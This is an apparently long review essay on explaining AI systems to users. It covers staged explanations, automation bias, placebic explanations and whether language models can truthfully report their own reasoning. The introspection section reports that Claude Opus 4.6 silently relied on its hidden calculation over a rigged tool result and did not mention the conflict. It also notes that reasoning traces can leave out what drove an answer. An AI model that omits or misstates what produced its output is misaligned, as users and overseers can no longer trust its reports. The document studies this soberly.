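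In Study 1, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both versions responding to Latin filler text, so that they would judge the displays rather than the treatment of particular words. They expected the word-level version to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24 for the other version. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). One participant felt more confident "knowing exactly how it comes up with its answers".

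Each participant then wrote at least 100 words with each version, half starting with the highlighting and half with the gauge alone. Their early enthusiasm for the highlighting disappeared. When asked which version they would use again, 37 chose the highlighting and 37 chose the gauge alone. Their ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ reliably between the two.

Thirteen of those who preferred the gauge alone said that the highlighting distracted them. However, scores on a standard mental workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions, so distraction may not fully explain their preference. The highlighting also exposed the model's mistakes. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw the E-meter mark it as unimportant, and "couldn't get past that". Showing only the gauge hid such mistakes without preventing them.

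Some people also thought the plainer version was cleverer. Of those who chose it, 24% said one reason was that it took the context of their writing into account, which neither version did. The gauge was therefore popular partly because of a false belief that the highlighting could have corrected. This counts in favour of hiding detail if the aim is for people to like the system, but against it if the aim is for them to understand it. Study 1 provides little more evidence about understanding, because it did not test whether participants could predict the gauge's reading.

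### "Can I click this?"

Study 2 was much smaller but gave a closer view of what people were thinking, because its twelve students talked aloud as they wrote. Six had the highlighting from the start. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished, and could then press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to reveal the highlighting. Two recordings failed, so the analysis covers ten students.

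Several students found the highlighting excessive, and one wanted it only on the "big emotionally heavy words". Students also objected to correct details. The model gives the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which puzzled them, although research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood.

Four of the twelve thought the gauge and the highlighting disagreed. Some had assumed the gauge compared the number of green and red words, but it also depends on their weights. If a text contains four words worth +2 each and one worth −10 (invented figures), the total is −2, and the gauge leans negative even though most of the coloured words are green. One student worked this out after noticing how far "upset" had moved the gauge.

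The gauge alone gave people even less information. In the companion paper, Springer and Whittaker report that only half of the students who started with it formed an accurate mental model. One suspected that the system was responding to tone of voice or was fake. Seeing the highlighting later seemed to clear up much of the confusion, though another student then found that their theory no longer held. With only six students in each group, these results are suggestive at best.

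The student who had suspected a fake then supplied the idea for a design. Having pressed the button once and seen the highlighted words, the student pointed at it again and asked, "Can I click this?" There was nothing more to see, but the student wanted bullet points on why the system worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker propose an E-meter that would answer such requests one press at a time:

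1. The gauge alone.
2. One sentence, saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. The few words that contributed most.
4. The other words that contributed.
5. How the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model.

They compare this to ordinary conversation, in which people explain things when the situation calls for it and find unprompted explanations odd. In their medical example, a doctor would first see a patient's risk score with a short explanation, then the factors that contributed most, and then similar patients and their outcomes. A doctor who kept asking would get a tool for changing the patient's details and seeing how the risk score changes. This last stage could improve the doctor's mental model more than the earlier ones, because it lets the doctor test predictions.

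The two studies prompted this design but did not test it, since the students had one button with one layer behind it. Nielsen would probably object to the number of layers, because he recommends stopping at two. He estimates, and admits he is guessing, that each extra level halves the chance that people will discover what is there. At that rate, about one user in 16 would find the E-meter's fifth layer.

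*Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019) describes a third experiment, on when people want the detail. Fifty-three people each wrote two texts with only the gauge showing. Three times during each text, the E-meter interrupted them and showed the highlighting for as long as they wanted. By the end, 52 of the 53 had an accurate idea of how the system worked.

People looked at the highlighting longest the first time, and most said this first look had improved their understanding. Later looks were shorter and made less difference. People also looked longer when the gauge had surprised them. Springer concludes that systems should show detail early on and when something violates users' expectations.

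Almost everyone who saw the highlighting understood the model, which is encouraging for a second layer. But progressive disclosure depends on people asking for more detail, and the E-meter showed the highlighting automatically. We can't tell from this experiment how many people would have pressed a button to see it.

### Corrections for unusual cases

In the E-meter, the simple account and the detailed one can't conflict, because the word weights add up to the rating. With a more complex target model, a simple account will be wrong about some cases, and a later stage has to correct it. If the later explanation is unrelated to the first, the user has to start again.

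Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, designed explanations whose later stages build on the earlier ones. They compare this to physics teaching, where students learn Newton's mechanics before special relativity. To explain a model that predicts house prices, they train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate its predictions. The surrogate multiplies each feature of a house by a fixed factor and adds up the results.

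In their example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price of most houses. Three bathrooms therefore add 3 × $17,000 = $51,000. Bathrooms in larger houses are worth more, perhaps because they have luxury fittings, so the explanation for a larger house adds a correction of $51,000 per bathroom. Three bathrooms now add

3 × ($17,000 + $51,000) = $204,000

A user who applied the first factor to the larger house would be $153,000 short. But that factor is still part of the right answer, so the user only has to remember the correction.

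The method builds the explanation by dividing the houses into groups and fitting the base factors to the largest group, the typical houses. It then fits corrections for the unusual group, with a penalty that pushes each correction towards zero unless it improves the fit enough to be worth learning.

The table compares this with three alternatives, for a model with four features and two groups of houses. The ratings are from Bo and colleagues, who rated memorability by how many factors a user has to remember.

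| Explanation | Factors to remember | Faithfulness | Memorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for all houses | 4 | Low | High |
| A separate set for each group | 8 | Medium | Medium to low |
| Base factors plus corrections | 4 to 8 | Medium | Medium to high |
| A new set for every house | 4 per house | High | Low |

If only two of the four features need correcting, the incremental explanation has six factors, while two separate sets have eight. The difference grows with the number of features that work the same way in both groups. If every feature works differently for unusual houses, both explanations have eight factors, although the user can still think of the second set as a change to the first.

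The method also has an advantage over a button, because the explanation for a larger house already includes the corrections. The owner doesn't have to know that the house is unusual and ask for them. This would matter even more for loans, because a simple account that fits most applicants will be least accurate for unusual ones, such as people with irregular incomes, who may most need a correct explanation.

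### Short or detailed, all at once or in steps

Progressive disclosure should help people take in more detail with less effort. Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this with 32 participants in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. Participants assessed AI systems using explanations of the training data, which covered how the systems' makers had collected the data, what it contained and what they intended it for. The four versions of the explanation were either short or detailed, and appeared either all at once or in steps that the user opened. Anik and Bunt judged understanding partly from the strengths and weaknesses that participants identified.

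The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but they increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them. Showing the explanation in steps did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made participants feel they had learned more.

These results weaken the case for staging. The participants wanted the detail and coped with it, although the usual reason for hiding detail is that people find it overwhelming. Even for the detailed versions, mental effort averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale, according to a second 2026 paper by Anik and Bunt, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. The one clear benefit of steps was that participants felt they had learned something, which people can feel even when they have learned nothing.

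A page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a more favourable account of the same experiment. It reports that people who opened the detailed explanation in steps took in significantly more content than the other groups and wrote the best critiques of the AI system. People who saw the detailed explanation all at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who saw the short ones. According to the page, people preferred the short explanations because they were comfortable to read, but these did not help them evaluate the system any better.

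If that is right, asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one. But the page contradicts the published abstract on both preference and effort, and the abstract is the safer guide on both. According to the page, the detailed explanation in steps was no more demanding than the short ones, and each participant saw only one of the four versions, which would make it hard for anyone to say which they preferred.

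The finding about critiques is consistent with the abstract, but it is weak evidence. If Anik divided 32 people evenly among four versions, each group had only eight. Anik and Bunt call the accuracy of critiques a limited measure of understanding, because people can name plausible strengths and weaknesses without understanding much. Participants also drew different conclusions from the same information, and more than one was defensible.

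Anik and Bunt also noticed that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, possibly favouring parts that supported their first impressions. They worry that such readers could feel well informed while having an incomplete mental model. The short explanations sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful. Anik and Bunt see this as a risk too, because people with too little information can't reason critically about a system, but some doubt seems sensible when an explanation gives little detail.

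### When people stop at the first layer

People who are tired or busy may never reach the detail. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) draws on interviews about explanations at work, and reports from one of them that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". Experts complained of AI explanations that showed people 30 plots at once. The paper recommends a short first layer with more detail on request. This is reasonable, but if people read only the first sentence, many of them will see no explanation beyond the first layer.

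Suppose the refused loan applicant reads "The main reason was low income" and stops there. The applicant finds a job that pays £40,000 and applies again. The debts and missed payments are the same, and the lender still counts the four years in the old job. The new score is 80 + 4 − 24 − 20 = 40, which is below the pass mark of 50, so the lender refuses again. The first layer was true, but the applicant also needed to know about the 20 points lost for missed payments, which were in the second layer.

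The applicant also had no reason to press the button, because the first answer seemed complete. Similarly, someone who believes the E-meter understands context will not ask whether it does. Springer and Whittaker accept that people are content with simple and often inaccurate ideas unless they care a lot about a decision or something very strange happens.

Nielsen answers that designers should never hide information that a decision depends on, such as prices, requirements and risks. By that rule, the loan applicant's first layer should give the score and the pass mark, and mention the missed payments. The rule is good, but Nielsen does not seem to follow it when he turns to AI. He recommends that an AI system give its verdict first and show error bars only on request. Yet whether a loan officer should accept the target model's recommendation surely depends on how likely it is to be wrong.

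Springer would treat high-stakes uses differently. A consumer product might hide complexity and let people rely on an approximate idea of how it works, but a medical system may need to make doctors question its predictions. Springer also says that designers need to expose and counteract any false beliefs users hold about a system. The explainer then has to find out what users believe, and so needs part of the user model that staging was meant to avoid.

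It may be possible to state the first layer's limits without making it much longer. The interface that Bo and colleagues built shows the surrogate's estimate next to the target model's prediction and indicates the gap between them, so users can see when the simple explanation does not account for the price. The E-meter could do something similar with one sentence under the gauge: "This rating adds up individual words, ignores context and is typically wrong by about 16 points." That would have contradicted the belief that led some people to prefer the plainer version. It might also have lowered their confidence, which was partly misplaced.

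Leaving something out on purpose can also make people think harder. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggestions from an AI system. Some got no explanation of the suggestions, some got a full one and some got a partial one, and the partial explanations reduced overreliance. This is some support for holding back detail, provided that users can tell something is missing, which they couldn't from an explanation like "The main reason was low income."

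Designers also need a different way to decide what goes in each layer. Nielsen recommends sorting software features by how often people use them, which makes sense because a rarely used command is usually one that few people need. But people may leave a detail of an explanation unopened because they don't know they need it. A lender might find that only 3% of refused applicants look at the points for missed payments, and conclude that the information belongs even deeper. It would learn more by asking the other 97% what they would change before applying again.

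## The case that fluent explanations earn unearned trust

Many users stop at the first layer of a staged explanation because it satisfies them. Critics of fluent explanations think this satisfaction is itself dangerous, because people who feel they understand a system have less reason to check it. Their case starts with aircraft, ships and factories, where people trusted machines too much or too little long before machines could give explanations.

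### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named four ways people deal with automation. Use is an operator's ordinary choice to switch it on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will then perform.

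Lee and See (2004) give real cases of misuse and disuse in *Trust in automation*. In the case of misuse, the automated navigation system of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In the case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A hypothetical example of abuse is a lender that automates its loan decisions and has one officer sign off 400 of them a day. The officer has little more than a minute for each, so misuse is almost guaranteed.

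Disuse is often reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights it will sound about 110 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false, so a crew that ignores it will usually be right.

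### Trusting the right system at the right time

Lee and See argue that when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, people let trust guide how much they rely on it. They describe three ways trust can fit a system well or badly.

Poorly calibrated trust can be too high or too low. If a model is right 80% of the time, a loan officer who expects 95% accuracy trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.

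Resolution is how far trust rises and falls with capability. Suppose the 80% is an average of 95% for salaried applicants and 65% for an equal number of self-employed ones. An officer who expects 82% for the first group and 78% for the second is right on average, but expects a gap of only 4 percentage points when the actual gap is 30.

Specificity can concern either functions or time. If a lender's system scores loans well but is bad at spotting forged payslips, a loan officer with high functional specificity would trust it only to score loans. An officer with high temporal specificity would trust the scores less when a recession made the model's training data a poor guide. One with low temporal specificity would rely on the model's long-run record and react late.

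### Missed events and false instructions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed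 to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed almost none of the six events, so the events were easy to see. Students with the aid missed about two in five. They also followed most of the wrong instructions, even though an instrument they knew was accurate contradicted each one.

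Participants relied on the aid too much even though they underrated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, but their average estimates were about 81% and 82%, respectively. Raising or lowering their general opinion of the aid would therefore not obviously have helped. Those who made more errors were also more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility.

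Skitka then tested 144 more students, some alone and some in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a reliable difference to either kind of error.

Professionals can also trust a computer too much. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators they could check. The article suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than blind faith, because a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume the computer has better information.

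### Why an explanation could make this worse

Skitka's students had gauges that did not depend on the aid, whereas a loan officer often has only the explanation, which may come from the same system that made the decision.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that support trust in a system: how well it has performed, how it works, and why it was built. People also infer one from another, so an officer who thinks the model's method is sensible will expect the model to perform well. This suggests that if the explanation describes a sensible method the model didn't use, the officer will expect good performance for a false reason.

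Ease of reading may also add to unearned trust. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and many think that people treat it as a sign of truth. The habit is reasonable, since a person who explains something clearly has often understood it, and familiar claims are easier to follow and more often true than strange ones. But a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so smoothness is a much poorer guide to whether its explanations are true.

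The experiments closest to this idea vary other surface features, such as whether an explanation looks sensible, contains a "because" or is long. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use a system that classified images and explained each result. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy depended on whether the explanations made sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. They underestimated the system when its explanations looked weak, whereas critics fear that people will overestimate systems whose explanations look good. The result still supports the critics' broader point, because the explanations' appearance affected participants' judgments more than the system's record did.

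### "Because I have to make copies"

The best-known evidence that an empty reason can work comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share who agreed.

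| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the second request contained no more information than the first. For a small favour, it worked as well as a request with a real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for such requests, which requires a reason but not a good one. When the favour was big, people seemed to think about the request, and the empty reason had no effect.

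Popular accounts often leave out the second half of that result, and the evidence for the first half is weak. The 60% and 93% come from two groups of 15, so the difference is five people. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the gap at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. Combining small and big favours reduces the gap to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is weak evidence of any effect.

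The post also describes a 1985 partial replication by Valerie Folkes that did not find the original pattern. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "I don't want to wait" than to someone who felt sick, so they were listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

That weaker claim may be enough for the critics. The result of the photocopier study depended on how much effort the favour took for the person granting it. A loan officer can accept a model's refusal with one click, however serious the consequences for the applicant.

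### A salad that nobody wanted

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives.

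Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebic ones, which have the form of an explanation but no content. The real explanation was that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, while the placebic one was that the app needed them "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| People out of ten who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
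|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, more people felt they had understood the algorithm after an explanation that told them nothing than after the real one, but with ten people in each group, the difference between eight and six means little. Eiband and colleagues do not test their results statistically. They recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with placebic ones, because a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any explanation at all.

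The salad choices are weaker evidence than they look, because the placebic explanation contained some information. People in the placebic group were told that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise of a better result is informative, and people without explanations apparently did not receive it. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so their choice was defensible if the promise was true.

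Plausible but bogus explanations do not always make people trust an AI more. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people an AI's predictions and asked them to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Perhaps this is because most people have opinions about pop songs, while far fewer have a sense of whether a stranger will repay a loan.

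### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil identified the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

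One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio operates. Someone who can get good answers from a chatbot might similarly think they know how it works.

People in the original experiment had the illusion before anybody explained anything to them. The critics' case also requires that receiving an explanation maintains the illusion or makes it worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers a prediction rather than a finding. It argues that the illusion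 will grow as answers from AI become easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used AI explanations. They ran a moderated study with 40 participants and then a second with 107 crowd workers. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven facts about each borrower and was right 83% of the time on cases kept out of its training.

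The explanations used Shapley values, which divide the gap between one borrower's predicted risk and the average prediction among that borrower's features:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution of feature 1 + ... + contribution of feature 7

The interface shaded each fact about a borrower according to its contribution. These contributions are accurate for that borrower but can mislead people about the next one. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points of risk only when a borrower is self-employed and also has a past default. Compared with someone who has neither feature, a borrower with both gets a contribution of 10 points from each. A lender who sees this may conclude that self-employment adds 10 points of risk, but it adds nothing for a self-employed borrower with no past default.

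Chromik and colleagues expected people to feel that they understood the model after reading such explanations, and then to lose confidence when examined on it. They found that perceived understanding did fall after the examination, and they suggest two causes. People generalize from the few cases they saw without noticing that other cases don't fit. They also mistake knowing which facts the model uses for knowing how it combines them.

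Ratings may fall because people had overestimated their understanding, or because a hard test shook the confidence of someone who understood quite well. But a test may be the only thing that exposes overestimation, and few people take one after reading an explanation. Expertise does not seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which even data scientists took visual explanations of models at face value and missed faults that the tools could have revealed.

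### What the model knows and what the reader believes

The critics' best evidence on language models comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and these can serve as a measure of its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the words. The study compared the models' confidence with people's confidence in their answers, using 301 participants and three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

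In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with the models' default explanations. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right.

They scored confidence in two ways. One was calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a person gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, the gap is 30 points. If they give ten others a 50% chance and five are right, the gap is zero, and the average error is 15 points. Readers' estimates had much larger calibration errors than the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how accurate the answers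 were.

The other score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings give 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
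| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. In a third condition, people saw only the answer and how sure the model was, with no explanation. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference.

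The result shows that an explanation can make people more confident without giving them anything that justifies it, though it concerns length rather than fluency, and a long text can be hard to read. People also respond to better cues, and the phrase "I am not sure" lowered their confidence considerably. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

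Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why default explanations sound too sure. The first is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has selected an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Whether people check

None of this would matter much if people checked what they read. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence, focusing on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. They distinguish three steps that researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer is wrong, trying to verify it, and relying on it or not. A user can suspect an error and never check, or check and miss it.

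All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine suspicion. Researchers have mostly used people's final decisions to infer whether they had doubts or checked anything. Blanchard and colleagues say that nobody has yet established whether people scrutinise these chatbots less than they would an ordinary search engine. It is therefore plausible that fluent answers stop people checking, but there is little direct evidence.

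The review is more informative about warnings. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its advice on diagnoses. Other measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe particular falsehoods. Skitka's "Verify" label was similar, in that it was a reminder to be careful with no indication of where care was needed. Descriptions of the kinds of case in which a system tends to fail looked more promising.

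Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without helping people evaluate it, whereas a link to a source makes the answer easier to check. One study in their review found that explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. This is a particular problem for a conversational explainer, which is supposed to detect misunderstandings through those questions.

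### The costs of doubting a good system

Defenders of explanations can reply that the same research shows distrust also leads to errors. Skitka's students made new kinds of error with the aid, but gave about five more correct responses per 100 than students without it. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They would have been right more often if they had overridden it less, even though it was wrong about half the time.

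People inclined to trust automation aren't necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

Accepting most answers unchecked can also be simple good sense. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × cost of that error > cost of checking

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking 1,000 answers would take about 83 hours and find at most ten errors, which is more than eight hours per error. If a typical error takes an hour to fix, checking every answer isn't worth the time.

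Critics can accept this and still worry about the ten errors, because some errors do far more harm than wasting an hour. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations made up by AI. A more reliable system also gives its users less practice at catching errors. An officer who sees 20 bad decisions in every 100 may learn to recognise them, but one who sees one in 1,000 probably won't.

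Rare errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose all ten fall among 50 self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. An officer who knew this could find every error by checking those 50 cases in just over four hours, or 25 minutes per error. An officer who can't tell which cases are risky has to either spend 83 hours checking all 1,000 or check none, and will reasonably check none. Attaching a confident, well-written explanation to every decision makes the 50 risky cases look like the rest.

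## Whether a language model can give a true account of itself

A loan officer could pick out the risky cases if each explanation described what the target model had actually done. Tailoring depends on the same condition, since putting the health app's reasons into words Margaret understands would help her only if they were the app's actual reasons. When the target model explains itself, the accuracy of the explanation depends on whether a language model can report what produced its own output.

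### A second run of the model

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model can't give a true account of itself. Suppose a model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The model runs again and produces one likely word after another, just as it did for the decision. A true account of the decision would have to draw on something like the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity at the time. If the model can't access that information while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the decision and the reason in a single message doesn't help, because the model still produces the reason in the same way as any other text.

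Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in two databases, which it named. Sarkar accepts that such explanations can help people think about an answer, but wants chatbots to present them differently. When asked to explain itself, a chatbot would first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against what it had written.

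The argument is valid, but its premise is a factual claim about how these models work. A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words. For each token it computes activations, lists of numbers that carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. When the model writes a later token, it can draw on the activations from earlier ones, including those that led to its answer. The model can therefore use more than the visible text when it answers a follow-up question in the same conversation.

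*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic researchers of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. By tracing causes inside the model, the researchers found signs that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and that this hidden result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

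A model's later output can therefore draw on its earlier hidden work, so Sarkar's premise is too strong. But the same model left that work out of its answer, which suggests that having the information does not ensure an accurate report. A model can also give a true explanation without access to its own internal workings. Anyone who reads the refused application could guess that low income was the reason, and so could a language model.

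### Looking for privileged access

Researchers call an inside view of this kind privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the reading when you wake. You can then correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. They say a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation or less.

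Song and colleagues were replying to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which had suggested that a model shows a minimal kind of introspection when it infers its sampling temperature from its own text. This setting controls how randomly the software picks each next token. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one.

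In a second study, each model judged both its own sentences and sentences that other models had written. The models did no better than chance at judging temperature, and they were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models'.

This result is clear, but temperature is an awkward test because the software applies it after the network has calculated how likely each next token is. The network gets no direct signal of it and could only infer it from how unlikely the chosen words were. A model might fail at this and still have access to how it weighed an applicant's income. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini Flash.

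Other studies have found an advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in how well they make any prediction of this kind. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which the similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report. The advantage doesn't come from introspection if a similar model predicts a model as well as the model predicts itself.

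A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude models this way by adding the activity pattern for a concept to their activations. The models sometimes detected the change. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect such a change even when they can't identify the concept.

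In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models even notice changes to their activations. The original experiment compared altered runs with normal ones, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same runs. Singh and colleagues added runs in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often said their activations had been changed in these runs, even after instructions on how to tell a change to their activations from the effect of a prompt. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude model from the original experiment, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations.

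The refused applicant needs much more from a model than the ability to detect something unusual, because a reason has to identify what mattered and how it affected the decision. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for and against models having privileged access to their own internal states. They conclude that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

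### What reasoning traces leave out

Early experiments showed that a reasoning trace could leave out what mattered, so it does not necessarily avoid Sarkar's problem, even though the model writes it before the answer and it can affect the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer came first in every worked example in the prompt, and models went on to favour the first option.

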